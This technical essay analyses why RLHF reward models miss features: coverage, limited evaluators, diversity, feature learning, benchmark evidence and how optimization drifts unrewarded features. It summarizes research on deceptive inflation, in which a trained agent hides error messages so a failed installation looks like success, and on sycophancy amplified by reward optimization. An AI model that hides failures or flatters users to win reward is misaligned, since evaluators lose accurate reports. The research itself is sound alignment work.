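When an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the training procedure alone determines the weight. Developers often use weight decay, a penalty on large weights that in its simplest form adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\eta\|^2$ to the average loss. If no training pair varies along $v$, the head's component along $v$ affects only the penalty, so its best value is zero and the head is blind to $v$. This head is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest of all heads that produce the same gaps on the training pairs.

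Without the penalty, each step of plain gradient descent is a weighted sum of the differences $d_i$, none of which has any component along $v$. The head keeps whatever component it had at the start. A head that starts at zero stays blind to $v$, while one that starts at random keeps an arbitrary weight. Nika and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start converges quickly to the best fit, but they measure the distance as $(\eta_t-\eta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\eta_t-\eta^*)$, which counts any error along an unvaried direction as zero. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale each coordinate separately, so their steps can acquire a component along $v$ even from a zero start.)

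When a feature varies only weakly, the penalty shrinks its estimated weight partway toward zero. If the two responses in each pair are about equally likely to be preferred, the penalty multiplies the estimated weight by about $(\lambda/4)/(\lambda/4+\mu)$. The table shows estimates and their standard errors for a true weight of 0.5 and 10,000 comparisons.

| Eigenvalue | No penalty | Penalty with $\mu=0.001$ |
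|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 ± 2 | 0.01 ± 0.05 |
| 0 | Starting value | 0 |

The penalty makes the middle estimate far more stable by making the model nearly blind. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) include this effect in their error bound for preference learning as a regularization bias, separate from sampling error. Stability can also be misleading, because retrained models that all shrink the weight to zero will give the same estimate.

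The table describes training that runs until the penalty has had its full effect, but fine-tuning is often too short for that. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step removes a millionth of an unvaried component. After 1,000 steps, 99.9% of a random starting value remains, so a developer who uses weight decay can still end up with an arbitrary weight.

### Evaluators who cannot see or judge the feature

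More comparisons fix poor coverage only if the labelers notice the feature. Suppose 10,000 pairs differ in the dose, but the labelers don't know the safe limit and choose as if the dose made no difference. The dose now has an eigenvalue of 1, and its estimated weight is 0 with a standard error of 0.02. This estimate is precise but wrong, and more labels from the same people will only shrink the standard error.

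*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent has to install Nvidia drivers and CUDA, a software package for graphics processors, and the evaluator reads the log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed installation produces the same log as no attempt. The evaluator judges that log by the average value of what might have happened, weighted by how likely each possibility seems.

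Let $G$ list the true value of every possible course of events, and let each row of the matrix $B$ contain the evaluator's probabilities for those events after one observation. The evaluator's choices follow $BG$, the expected values after each observation. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything, so it learns to give each course of events the value of its observation. Any two courses that look the same receive the same score, so the failed installation scores no worse than no attempt. If the evaluator seldom suspects suppression, the highest-scoring policy is to attempt the installation with errors hidden, because the log still shows a success but not a failure.

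Lang and colleagues prove that when RLHF's best policy differs from the truly best policy in this way, the RLHF policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy makes the evaluator overestimate its results more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better. Overjustification means that the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimation but achieves less true value, for example by filling the log with unwanted details. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation and that the comparison data are unlimited.

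A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could try to infer $G$ from their choices. But even unlimited feedback determines $G$ only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*, the set of changes $G'$ with $BG'=0$ that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to an evaluator whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance of suppression, then raising the value of success with suppression by 9 and lowering the value of success without it by 1 leaves the average unchanged. The evaluator would make the same choices under either set of values, so modeling the evaluator's beliefs still leaves $G$ undetermined along this blind direction.

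The ambiguity can also vanish, as in a second example, which involves installing the software library NumPy. There, only one kind of change satisfies $BG'=0$, and no assignment of rewards to individual states produces it. Lang and colleagues simulated four versions of their two examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while a method given the evaluator's true beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the one failure and in one of the successes, which they attribute to luck. These are very small problems with a simulated evaluator, and no developer knows real evaluators' beliefs exactly. However, Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

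People are unlikely to hold probabilities over whole sequences of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that an evaluator forms a belief about how strongly each feature is present. The analysis then resembles the coverage argument, except that comparisons give information about differences in *believed* features. The ambiguity disappears if the believed feature vectors for everything evaluators are shown span all the combinations of features that can occur.

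Their model also covers evaluators who see everything but lack the competence to judge it, such as someone reading a long mathematical proof. Showing the full log helps with suppressed errors, but showing the full answer doesn't help a labeler who doesn't know how much paracetamol is safe. Judging that answer takes a pharmacist or a labeler with a reference book.

A reward model sometimes receives less information than the people whose judgments it must predict. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that two histories can end in the same observation but deserve different rewards, so a reward model that receives only the latest observation can't distinguish them. For example, if a patient mentions liver disease early in a conversation and the reward model receives only the last exchange, it must give the standard paracetamol dose the same score as if the patient had never mentioned the disease, however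 many comparisons it trains on. Zolnouri and Cayci propose giving the reward model an estimate of the hidden situation, based on the whole history. But the estimate comes from a learned model of how situations change, and its errors carry over into the reward.

### Properties that no single response has

A reward model could have perfect labels and unlimited data and still miss diversity. The average score of a policy is

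$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diagnoses equally well, and a hospital would like the system to suggest each of them half the time. Let one policy always give the first diagnosis and another always give the second. A policy that mixes them evenly gets exactly the average of their two scores, so it can't beat both. No choice of $r$ changes this. The definition of a blind direction doesn't even apply, since it compares two responses and diversity belongs to the whole distribution.

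(The KL penalty does depend on the whole distribution, but it only pulls the policy toward the reference policy's diversity, whether or not that is the right amount.)

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with rewards that check answers against known correct ones, so errors in a learned reward model could not affect the result. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a medical dataset in which each case has a set of plausible diagnoses. After ordinary training on single answers, the model was sampled three times per case. Its answers had a diversity score of 0.62, where 1 means that all three differ, and 62% of them were correct.

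Puri and colleagues had the model list three diagnoses in one response and rewarded it for each correct one, with a further reward for not repeating itself. This makes diversity a property of a single response, so it can be scored. After this training, all three diagnoses differed and 79% were correct, but the first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training. Much of the diversity was also available without retraining. When asked for a list, the ordinarily trained model had a diversity score of 0.99, although only 67% of its diagnoses were correct.

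A reward for single answers can encourage some properties of many responses, such as calibration. Calibration means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, which nobody can check from one answer. Puri and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the reward. The score is $(q-c)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating certainty. The expected penalty is always lowest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being correct. This works because calibration improves as each answer's confidence gets closer to its own chance of being correct, whereas the value of a second diagnosis depends on what the system says in its other responses.

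### Features that the network has not learned

The coverage argument assumes the hidden states are already fixed. If the network maps the right dose and the wrong dose to the same hidden state, no reward head can separate them, and the feature difference is zero even in pairs written to vary the dose. When no linear head can express the true reward, the bound from Nika and colleagues includes an added constant that more comparisons don't reduce. A network can avoid this limit by learning a better hidden state.

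*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) studies how a reward model learns features in a simplified setting, the Gaussian single-index model. Each input is a vector $x$ of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. The true reward, $r^*(x)=\sigma^*(\langle\theta^*,x\rangle)$, is a polynomial $\sigma^*$ of the input's projection onto one hidden direction $\theta^*$, and the network trains on noisy values of it. The first-layer neurons start in random directions, with a cosine to $\theta^*$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, so training has to turn them toward $\theta^*$.

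The difficulty of finding $\theta^*$ depends on the shape of $\sigma^*$. If the reward rises steadily along $\theta^*$, it correlates with the input, and even a badly aimed neuron gets a useful signal. If the reward is highest in the middle and falls equally on both sides, as it might with an answer's length, this correlation is zero and the network must rely on a curved pattern. The *information exponent* $k$ is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial ($z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$, and so on) that correlates with $\sigma^*$. The initial signal is proportional to the cosine between the neuron and $\theta^*$ raised to the power $k-1$. The number of samples needed to detect this signal amid noise grows as one over the signal squared, or about $d^{\,k-1}$ for $k\ge2$.

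For example, the function $\sigma^*(z)=-(z^4-6z^2+3)$ has two equal peaks with a dip between them and an information exponent of 4. Learning it at $d=4{,}096$ takes an estimated 70 billion or so samples, ignoring constants. The data covers the feature well, since it varies in every sample and fully determines the reward, but the network starts too far from the feature for training to pick up its effect.

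Transforming the labels can make the feature easier to learn. The square of this polynomial does correlate with $z^2-1$, so the polynomial's *generative exponent*, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve, is 2. Higuchi and colleagues show that weighting each sample by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is its noisy reward, lowers the difficulty to the level set by the generative exponent. A constant fraction of the neurons then learn $\theta^*$ in roughly $d$ steps, which means thousands of steps instead of billions.

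This holds only if the temperature $\beta_1$ is above a threshold that doesn't depend on $d$. Below it, a few misleading high-reward samples may dominate training before the network has learned the feature. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, which weakens the signal again. Once the neurons are aligned with the feature, lowering the temperature is safe.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A reward model starts from a pretrained network, which probably already represents many relevant features. It also learns from choices between responses instead of numerical rewards. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't use exponential weights, though Higuchi and colleagues cite work in which other training methods also lower the exponent.

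The single-index model also leaves out competition between features, because only one direction matters in it. In Bradley-Terry training, a pair loses its influence once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin, whichever feature produced the margin. If fluency already separates two answers by 3 points, the pair's weight in the gradient is less than a tenth of what it would be if the answers had equal scores, so the network learns little from the fact that the fluent answer also has the right dose.

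The linear argument is limited for deep networks because training the whole network changes the hidden states, and therefore $\Sigma$. A covariance matrix computed from the finished model's hidden states shows how the data constrain its head, given those states, but not which features earlier layers failed to extract. One can extend the calculation by replacing $\phi$ with the gradient of the score with respect to all the network's weights, but this approximation requires the weights to stay close to where they started. Liu and colleagues note that its quality for deep reward models has not been fully studied.

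A deep reward model can learn about more or fewer features than the number of training pairs suggests. If the pretrained network represents wrong doses and wrong dates by similar shifts in the hidden state, the reward model will also learn about doses from comparisons about dates. If the network represents them separately, the score for a wrong dose may remain arbitrary even after training on many comparisons about dates.

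## Relevant features that current reward models miss

Only a test can show whether a particular reward model misses a feature. Researchers usually take a good answer, damage one property that matters, keep the rest as similar as they can, and check which version scores higher. The score gap in such a matched pair is roughly

$$r(\text{good})-r(\text{damaged})=a+b,$$

where $a$ is the effect of the damaged property and $b$ is the effect of everything else that changed along with it. When the damaged answer wins, $a$ may be near zero. The model is then blind to the property, and some accident of wording decides. But $a$ may also be negative, which means that the model favors the damage, or positive but too small to outweigh an opposing $b$.

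The share of pairs that a model ranks correctly doesn't separate these cases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but swapping 16% halved the average score gap in the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it in the larger one. A model trained on pure noise ranked responses by length. So a model that has learned nothing about quality may still rank far more or far fewer than half the pairs correctly if the good and damaged answers differ in length.

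### Legal answers with one flaw

*HARVE* introduced REWARDHACKBENCH, a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs. For 784 of them, two New York attorneys drafted or revised legal questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the sound ones. The other 419 pairs, whose lengths are not controlled in the same way, come from LLMBar, an older test of whether evaluators notice when an answer departs from its instructions.

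*HARVE* tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on 967 of the pairs and used the rest to develop its editing method. The sound answer scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model. This rate varied more with the kind of flaw than with the model.

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest of eight models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses who must prove the case | 87% | 100% | 97% |
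| Bends the reasoning toward what the user wants | 51% | 99% | 84% |
| Cites an invented court case | 34% | 98% | 77% |
| Adds citations that don't support the point | 46% | 96% | 71% |
| Answers a neighboring question | 45% | 90% | 67% |
| Omits one element of a legal test | 46% | 79% | 62% |
| Drops needed caveats such as "likely" | 21% | 77% | 60% |

The two flaws that are hardest to detect both remove something the reader needs, whereas a reversed burden of proof adds a false statement. Reward models may be worse at detecting omissions, but two categories of 70 test pairs each are weak evidence for a general rule.

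The 21% belongs to GRM-Llama-3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model that scored the sound answer higher in 15 of 70 pairs. Random guessing would do that badly only once or twice in a million tries, so the model's score is not flat. *HARVE* reports the cosine between the reward head and the average shift in hidden state from sound to flawed answers, but not the score gaps. With a linear head, this cosine has the same sign as the average gap in favor of the flawed answer. For dropped caveats in GRM-Llama-3.2, the cosine is 0.33, where a random direction would give about 0.02, and the flawed answer scored higher in all 20 of the training pairs. The model rewards the removal of caveats, which fits the bias against expressed uncertainty that Fein and colleagues found. In the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2, the cosine is −0.19, so dropping caveats lowers the average score, as it should.

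Omitted legal elements look more like a blind direction. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the cosine lies between −0.02 and 0.02, about what a random direction would give. The flawed answer scored higher in 7, 11 and 12 of the 20 training pairs, and the models' accuracy on the test pairs was somewhat better than chance, at 57% to 69%. Large score gaps can cancel out in an average, so determining whether the direction is blind would require comparing each pair's gap with the gap that a harmless rewrite produces.

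The invented court cases in *HARVE* are a weaker test than they seem. In the example pair it prints, the sound answer cites no cases and the flawed one cites a fictional case. A reward model with no information about whether the case exists would pass if it penalized citations and fail if it rewarded them. Comparing an answer that cites a real case with one that cites an invented case would be a better test.

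### Answers to the wrong question

One 7-billion-parameter model in the table scored a good answer to a neighboring question above an answer to the question asked more than half the time. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested how much scores depend on the question, using four mathematics reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct. It measured the absolute change in score after deleting the question, replacing it with the question from another problem, or changing its numbers at random. Deleting the question changed scores least, replacing it changed them more, and changing the numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school problems.

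They also let the reward models choose among sampled solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Selection | Llama 1B solutions, best of 8 | Qwen 7B solutions, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Reward model sees the right question | 35.2 | 66.5 |
| Question deleted | 32.2 | 66.1 |
| Another problem's question | 24.0 | 65.4 |

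The paper concludes that reward models judge whether a solution is internally coherent more than whether it solves the problem. The deletion result is weak evidence for this. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reader can reconstruct most of the problem from it, and deleting the question doesn't make the solution any worse. Changing the numbers does make a correct solution wrong, and there the scores moved most. (Because the paper reports absolute changes, a rise counts the same as a fall, so the size of the change doesn't prove that the models penalized the mismatch.)

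In the last row, every candidate answers some other problem, so all are wrong, and a reward model that fully used the question would have no basis for preferring one of them. Selection would do no better than taking a single answer, which is what happened with the Llama solutions. With the Qwen solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model kept about half of its benefit, so it was still picking out well-made solutions to the wrong problem. This partial blindness to the question varies between models.

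The same experiment would be hard to interpret for a model trained on preference pairs, which don't determine how scores on different prompts compare. As *Poolwise* (2026) points out, moving an answer to another prompt can therefore change its score by an amount the training data didn't determine. Comparing a responsive and an unresponsive answer to the same prompt avoids this problem.

### Factual errors

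In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave reward models one accurate and three inaccurate answers to each of 475 questions, mostly from real users. A model passes when it scores the accurate answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and the researchers discarded roughly 30% of the questions because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about which answer was most accurate. The leading models passed 67% to 87% of the time, so they do respond to many factual errors. Their failures are harder to interpret, because the four answers often come from different language models and differ in much besides accuracy.

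Some of the inaccurate answers contain natural errors, which language models made without being told to. Others come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to insert subtle errors. Reward models did worst when all the inaccurate answers contained natural errors. The final benchmark mixes 213 natural cases with 269 instructed ones to keep it large enough, so its scores probably overstate how well reward models catch natural errors, which are the kind a policy in training makes, at least at first. The same concern applies to REWARDHACKBENCH, because a language model was instructed to write its legal flaws.

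According to Wang and colleagues, the wrong answer in the chat portion of another benchmark, RM-Bench, is a GPT-4o answer with factual errors inserted. The hard version also gives the wrong answer a more elaborate style than the correct one, so that style is meant to favor the wrong answer every time. Of the eight models that *HARVE* tested, seven scored the correct answer higher in only 17% to 33% of these comparisons, and the eighth did so in 55%. Those seven low rates show that style outweighed accuracy, but not whether accuracy affected the score slightly or not at all.

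The position of an error also matters. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made pairs of copies of each answer, inserting a false statement into one copy and a similar true statement at the same place in the other. They did the same with harmful and harmless phrases. With one insertion point per thousand tokens, this produced 7,200 pairs.

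Huang and colleagues found that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model was more accurate when the error came near the end of the answer, and that answer length had little effect. GPT-4o, used as a judge, became less accurate as answers grew longer and did worst on errors in the middle. They suggest that Skywork's model favors the end because the differences between its training pairs tend to fall late in the text. They report accuracy and not score gaps, but a model that favored false statements would presumably favor them wherever they appeared. The model's lower accuracy on earlier errors therefore more likely reflects a response to errors that weakens with distance from the end.

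The clearest flat scores come from language models that grade each answer with a number. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best answer 73.6% of the time when given all the candidates together, but only 40.8% of the time when grading them separately. GPT-4.1 dropped from 74.6% to 53.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to tied grades, which they count as failures, and Malik and colleagues found many ties on a scale of 1 to 10. The models can often distinguish the answers, but their grades are too coarse to reflect the difference.

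### The case that oversensitivity is the main defect

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite diagnosis in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They argue that reward models separate good answers from bad ones well, and that arbitrary score differences among equally good answers cause the damage. For example, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 but Farah −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who didn't win that year.

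They measure the two abilities separately. With $u$ for true quality and $\epsilon$ for a gap small enough to ignore,

$$\text{discriminative ability}=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big),$$
$$\text{specificity}=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

A blind direction makes a reward model worse at ranking better answers above worse ones, while oversensitivity makes it worse at scoring equally good answers as tied. A model can do perfectly on one and badly on the other. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds $s$ points, and each score also contains an independent error spread evenly between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. A worse answer then never outscores a better one. But if answers count as tied only when their scores differ by at most $\epsilon = s/10$, only 19% of equally good pairs are tied.

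On the 102 questions in RewardBench 2 that have many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," four popular reward models had discriminative ability of 93% to 99% but specificity of only 35% to 45%. For these results, $\epsilon$ was a tenth of the spread of scores on each question.

Those figures show widespread oversensitivity, but they don't rule out blindness, because the wrong answers in the test are plainly wrong and nothing in it resembles a missing caveat or an omitted legal element. The GRM model in this test had a discriminative ability of 97%, while a model from the same family scored the sound legal answer higher in only 21% of the caveat pairs. Arbitrary noise also can't explain why the flawed answer scored higher in all 20 training pairs in the caveat experiment.

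Oversensitivity also appears when the prompt changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave systematically higher scores under the white and male versions. The size of the shift depended on which prompt the response was written for, because the model gave a bonus to responses tailored to the prompt. GRPO would cancel out a constant offset but not this bonus, so it would train the policy to answer the two groups differently.

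As a remedy, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times with a few of its connections randomly switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They merge responses whose scores are probably close and replace the scores with whole-number ranks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on the original and the merged scores. Merging improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made none significantly worse, although one merged run collapsed on mathematics. With GRM and a weak KL penalty, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with the original scores and 45.9% with the merged ones, so merging mostly prevented harm.

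But merging can create blind directions. It cut GRM's discriminative ability from 97% to 83% while raising its specificity from 41% to 79%. For the Skywork models, two scores count as close if they differ by less than 10 points, though under the Bradley-Terry formula a gap of that size means the higher-scoring response is almost certain to be preferred. If giving the correct dose adds 2 points to a response's score, merging will often erase the difference. The training experiments would probably not have detected this loss, because they measured mathematics and compliance with checkable instructions.

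### Differences between models and sizes

Larger reward models miss less, but they still have weak spots. InternLM2's average on REWARDHACKBENCH rose from 70% with 1.8 billion parameters to 80% with 20 billion. The rate for omitted legal elements rose from 46% to 61%, while the rate for dropped caveats barely changed, from 74% to 77%. The larger version did worse on unsupportive citations, at 79% compared with 96%. A 3-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 83%, higher than the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.

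Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, so they could compare model sizes using the same training data. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised factual accuracy by about 7 points for each of two base models. Training data mattered at least as much. Across five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, those trained on the Tulu preference data scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factual accuracy than those trained on Skywork's. The Tulu set is more than three times as large. Its preferences also come from GPT-4o, which helped label the benchmark, so part of the advantage may be agreement with GPT-4o. Models trained on the Skywork data were usually better at recognizing responsive answers, often by a wide margin.

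Each of the eight models in REWARDHACKBENCH scores below 70% on at least one kind of flaw, and none exceeds 79% on omitted elements or dropped caveats. The misses are therefore systematic in these two categories, but the models don't share one blind direction. Dropping caveats raises the average score in some models and lowers it in others, which is expected if ordinary preference data don't determine the reward for caveats. Because the models also differ in their base networks and training data, confirming this explanation would require training several reward models on the same data and comparing their score gaps. All eight models are open, so these results may not apply to the private reward models that leading companies use.

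## How optimization changes a feature the reward does not measure

Optimization usually changes a policy's overall dose accuracy, even if the reward model gives the right dose and the wrong dose the same score and the policy therefore gains nothing by changing the dose. Among answers with equal scores, though, ideal training leaves dose accuracy where it was under the reference policy.

### Responses with equal scores

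The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $\exp((r_1-r_2)/\beta)$. When the two scores are equal, this factor is 1 and the ratio keeps its reference value, whatever $\beta$ is. So if the reference policy gives the right dose nine times as often as the wrong one within a level set, the optimized policy does too. The KL penalty is responsible for this. As Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows, $\pi^*$ has the smallest divergence from the reference policy of all policies with the same average reward. Moving probability between equally scored responses would add divergence and earn nothing. (Best-of-n keeps these ratios as well if it breaks ties at random, since it chooses by score alone.)

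Optimization preserves the reference policy's ratio between equally scored responses even when that ratio is bad. If the reference policy suggests one of two equally scored diagnoses 99 times as often as the other, the optimized policy will too. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore attributes lost diversity to the optimum itself.

Suppose a reward model gives polished answers 1 point and plain answers 0, and ignores the dose. Optimization can still change the overall share of right doses, because it moves probability from the low-scoring level set (plain answers) to the high-scoring one (polished answers).

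| Answer | Score | Reference policy | Optimum at $1/\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right dose | 0 | 45% | 4% |
| Plain, wrong dose | 0 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Polished, right dose | 1 | 30% | 57% |
| Polished, wrong dose | 1 | 20% | 38% |

The dose is right in 60% of polished answers and 90% of plain ones, both before and after optimization. But optimization makes nearly all answers polished, so the overall share of right doses falls from 75% to 61%. It can't fall below 60% here, because that is the rate for polished answers alone. If polished answers had been more accurate than plain ones, overall accuracy would have risen.

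Let $m(s)$ be the average accuracy of the reference policy's answers that score $s$. The exact optimum changes how often each score occurs but not $m$, so a feature the reward does not measure can change only through its association with the rewarded features. Practical algorithms only approximate this optimum and can cause some additional drift.

### The covariance identity

How fast the feature moves follows from a short calculation. Write $t=1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for an average under the optimum at that strength, $\pi_t$. For a given prompt,

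$$\log\pi_t(y)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+t\,r(y)-\log Z(t).$$

The derivative of $\log Z(t)$ is the average reward $\mathbb{E}_t[r]$, so the log-probability of each response changes at the rate $r(y)-\mathbb{E}_t[r]$. Responses that score above the current average become more common and the others become rarer. For any feature $f$, the average then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[f]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[f\,(r-\mathbb{E}_t[r])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(f,r),$$

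an identity that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). If $f$ is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, so the learned score never falls. If $f$ is accuracy, the average rises or falls according to whether accurate answers currently tend to score higher or lower. A feature that hardly varies has a covariance near zero, so a reference policy that almost never gets the dose wrong will lose accuracy slowly at first.

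The covariance refers to the current policy, and it can change sign as the policy moves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the whole change since the start as

$$\mathbb{E}_t[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(f,\,e^{t r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{t r}\big]}.$$

For small $t$ this is about $t\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(f,r)$. For large $t$ the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the highest scores, and a few rare responses can reverse the direction of the change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with three outputs, two with probability 49% each and one with 2%. The reward correlates positively with true acceptability at the start, but the rare output has the highest reward and low acceptability, so strong optimization concentrates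 probability on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a similar example with five outputs, in which the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of sycophancy's association with reward predicts the direction in which sycophancy drifts. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and generated 128 responses to each, half agreeing with the user and half correcting the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-n selection made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The score gap was measured on responses from a different model than the one best-of-n sampled from, so the association carried over from one model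 to another. If both had used the same responses, the result would have been close to a tautology.

### A case with numbers

Suppose the polish $p$ and accuracy $a$ of the reference policy's answers are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of −0.4, perhaps because the most polished answers leave out awkward details. The reward is polish alone.

Multiplying a normal density by $e^{tp}$ only shifts it, since $e^{-p^2/2+tp}$ is proportional to a bell curve centered at $t$. The variances and the correlation stay the same, so each unit of $t$ raises average polish by 1 and lowers average accuracy by 0.4. At $t=3$, average polish has risen by 3 and average accuracy has fallen by 1.2.

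*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence of policies of this form grows at the rate $t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$. If the variance stays at 1, the divergence is $t^2/2$, which is 4.5 nats at $t=3$. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at about $n=245$, where it would raise polish by about 2.8 and lower accuracy by about 1.1.

Suppose the true value of an answer is $0.3p+a$. Polish then adds 0.9 and accuracy subtracts 1.2, for a net change of −0.3. This loss was predictable before any optimization, because the covariance of true value with the reward is $0.3-0.4=-0.1$ under the reference policy. That covariance stays constant in this example, so true value falls by 0.1 for each unit of $t$, and any amount of optimization does harm. If polish were worth 0.5 per unit instead, true value would rise by 0.1 per unit of $t$ indefinitely. Leaving accuracy out of the reward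 would then make optimization less useful but not harmful.

So this model can produce a steady loss or a steady gain, but not the rise and fall of overoptimization, which requires the covariance to change sign. The simplest way to get this is to make accuracy depend nonlinearly on polish. Let accuracy be $-0.05\,(p^2-1)$ plus independent noise, so that it is uncorrelated with polish at the start but falls faster and faster as polish becomes extreme. The average of $p^2$ at strength $t$ is $1+t^2$, so the average change in true value is $0.3t-0.05t^2$.

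| $1/\beta$ | KL divergence (nats) | Change in true value, straight relationship | Change in true value, bent relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | −0.3 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 18 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 40.5 | −0.9 | −1.35 |

The bent case is $d\,(0.42-0.1\,d)$, where $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is the distance. This has the same form as the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n selection. The match is suggestive at most, since many causes would produce a curve close to a parabola.

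### Limited resources

One possible reason for such a bend is that polish and accuracy draw on the same limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a robot that changes the state of the world on a person's behalf. The state has $L$ attributes, and the person's utility $U$ increases with each of them. Feasible states satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also increases with each attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The robot's proxy reward increases with some attributes but leaves out at least one. The robot keeps increasing this reward until it approaches the highest value the constraint allows.

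If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, which would improve the proxy further.

That need not be bad for the person, who may not care much about the omitted attribute. The main theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. Suppose that for every level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for any $u$, completely optimizing any such proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness this guarantee fails for some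 incomplete proxy.

One set of sufficient conditions is that utility and resource use are both sums over attributes, that more of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that each attribute's *sensitivity* (the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it) falls toward zero as the attribute grows. Falling sensitivity produces the rise before the fall because moving resources to a neglected attribute is worthwhile only at first.

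Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, and none can go below zero. Utility starts at 16. If the recommender raises revenue and quality together at the expense of the other two, utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. It ends at 14.1, with revenue and quality at 7.07 and nothing left of diversity or well-being. (The floor at zero keeps the final loss small. If well-being could become very negative, and pushing it down freed more resources, the loss could be as large as one likes.)

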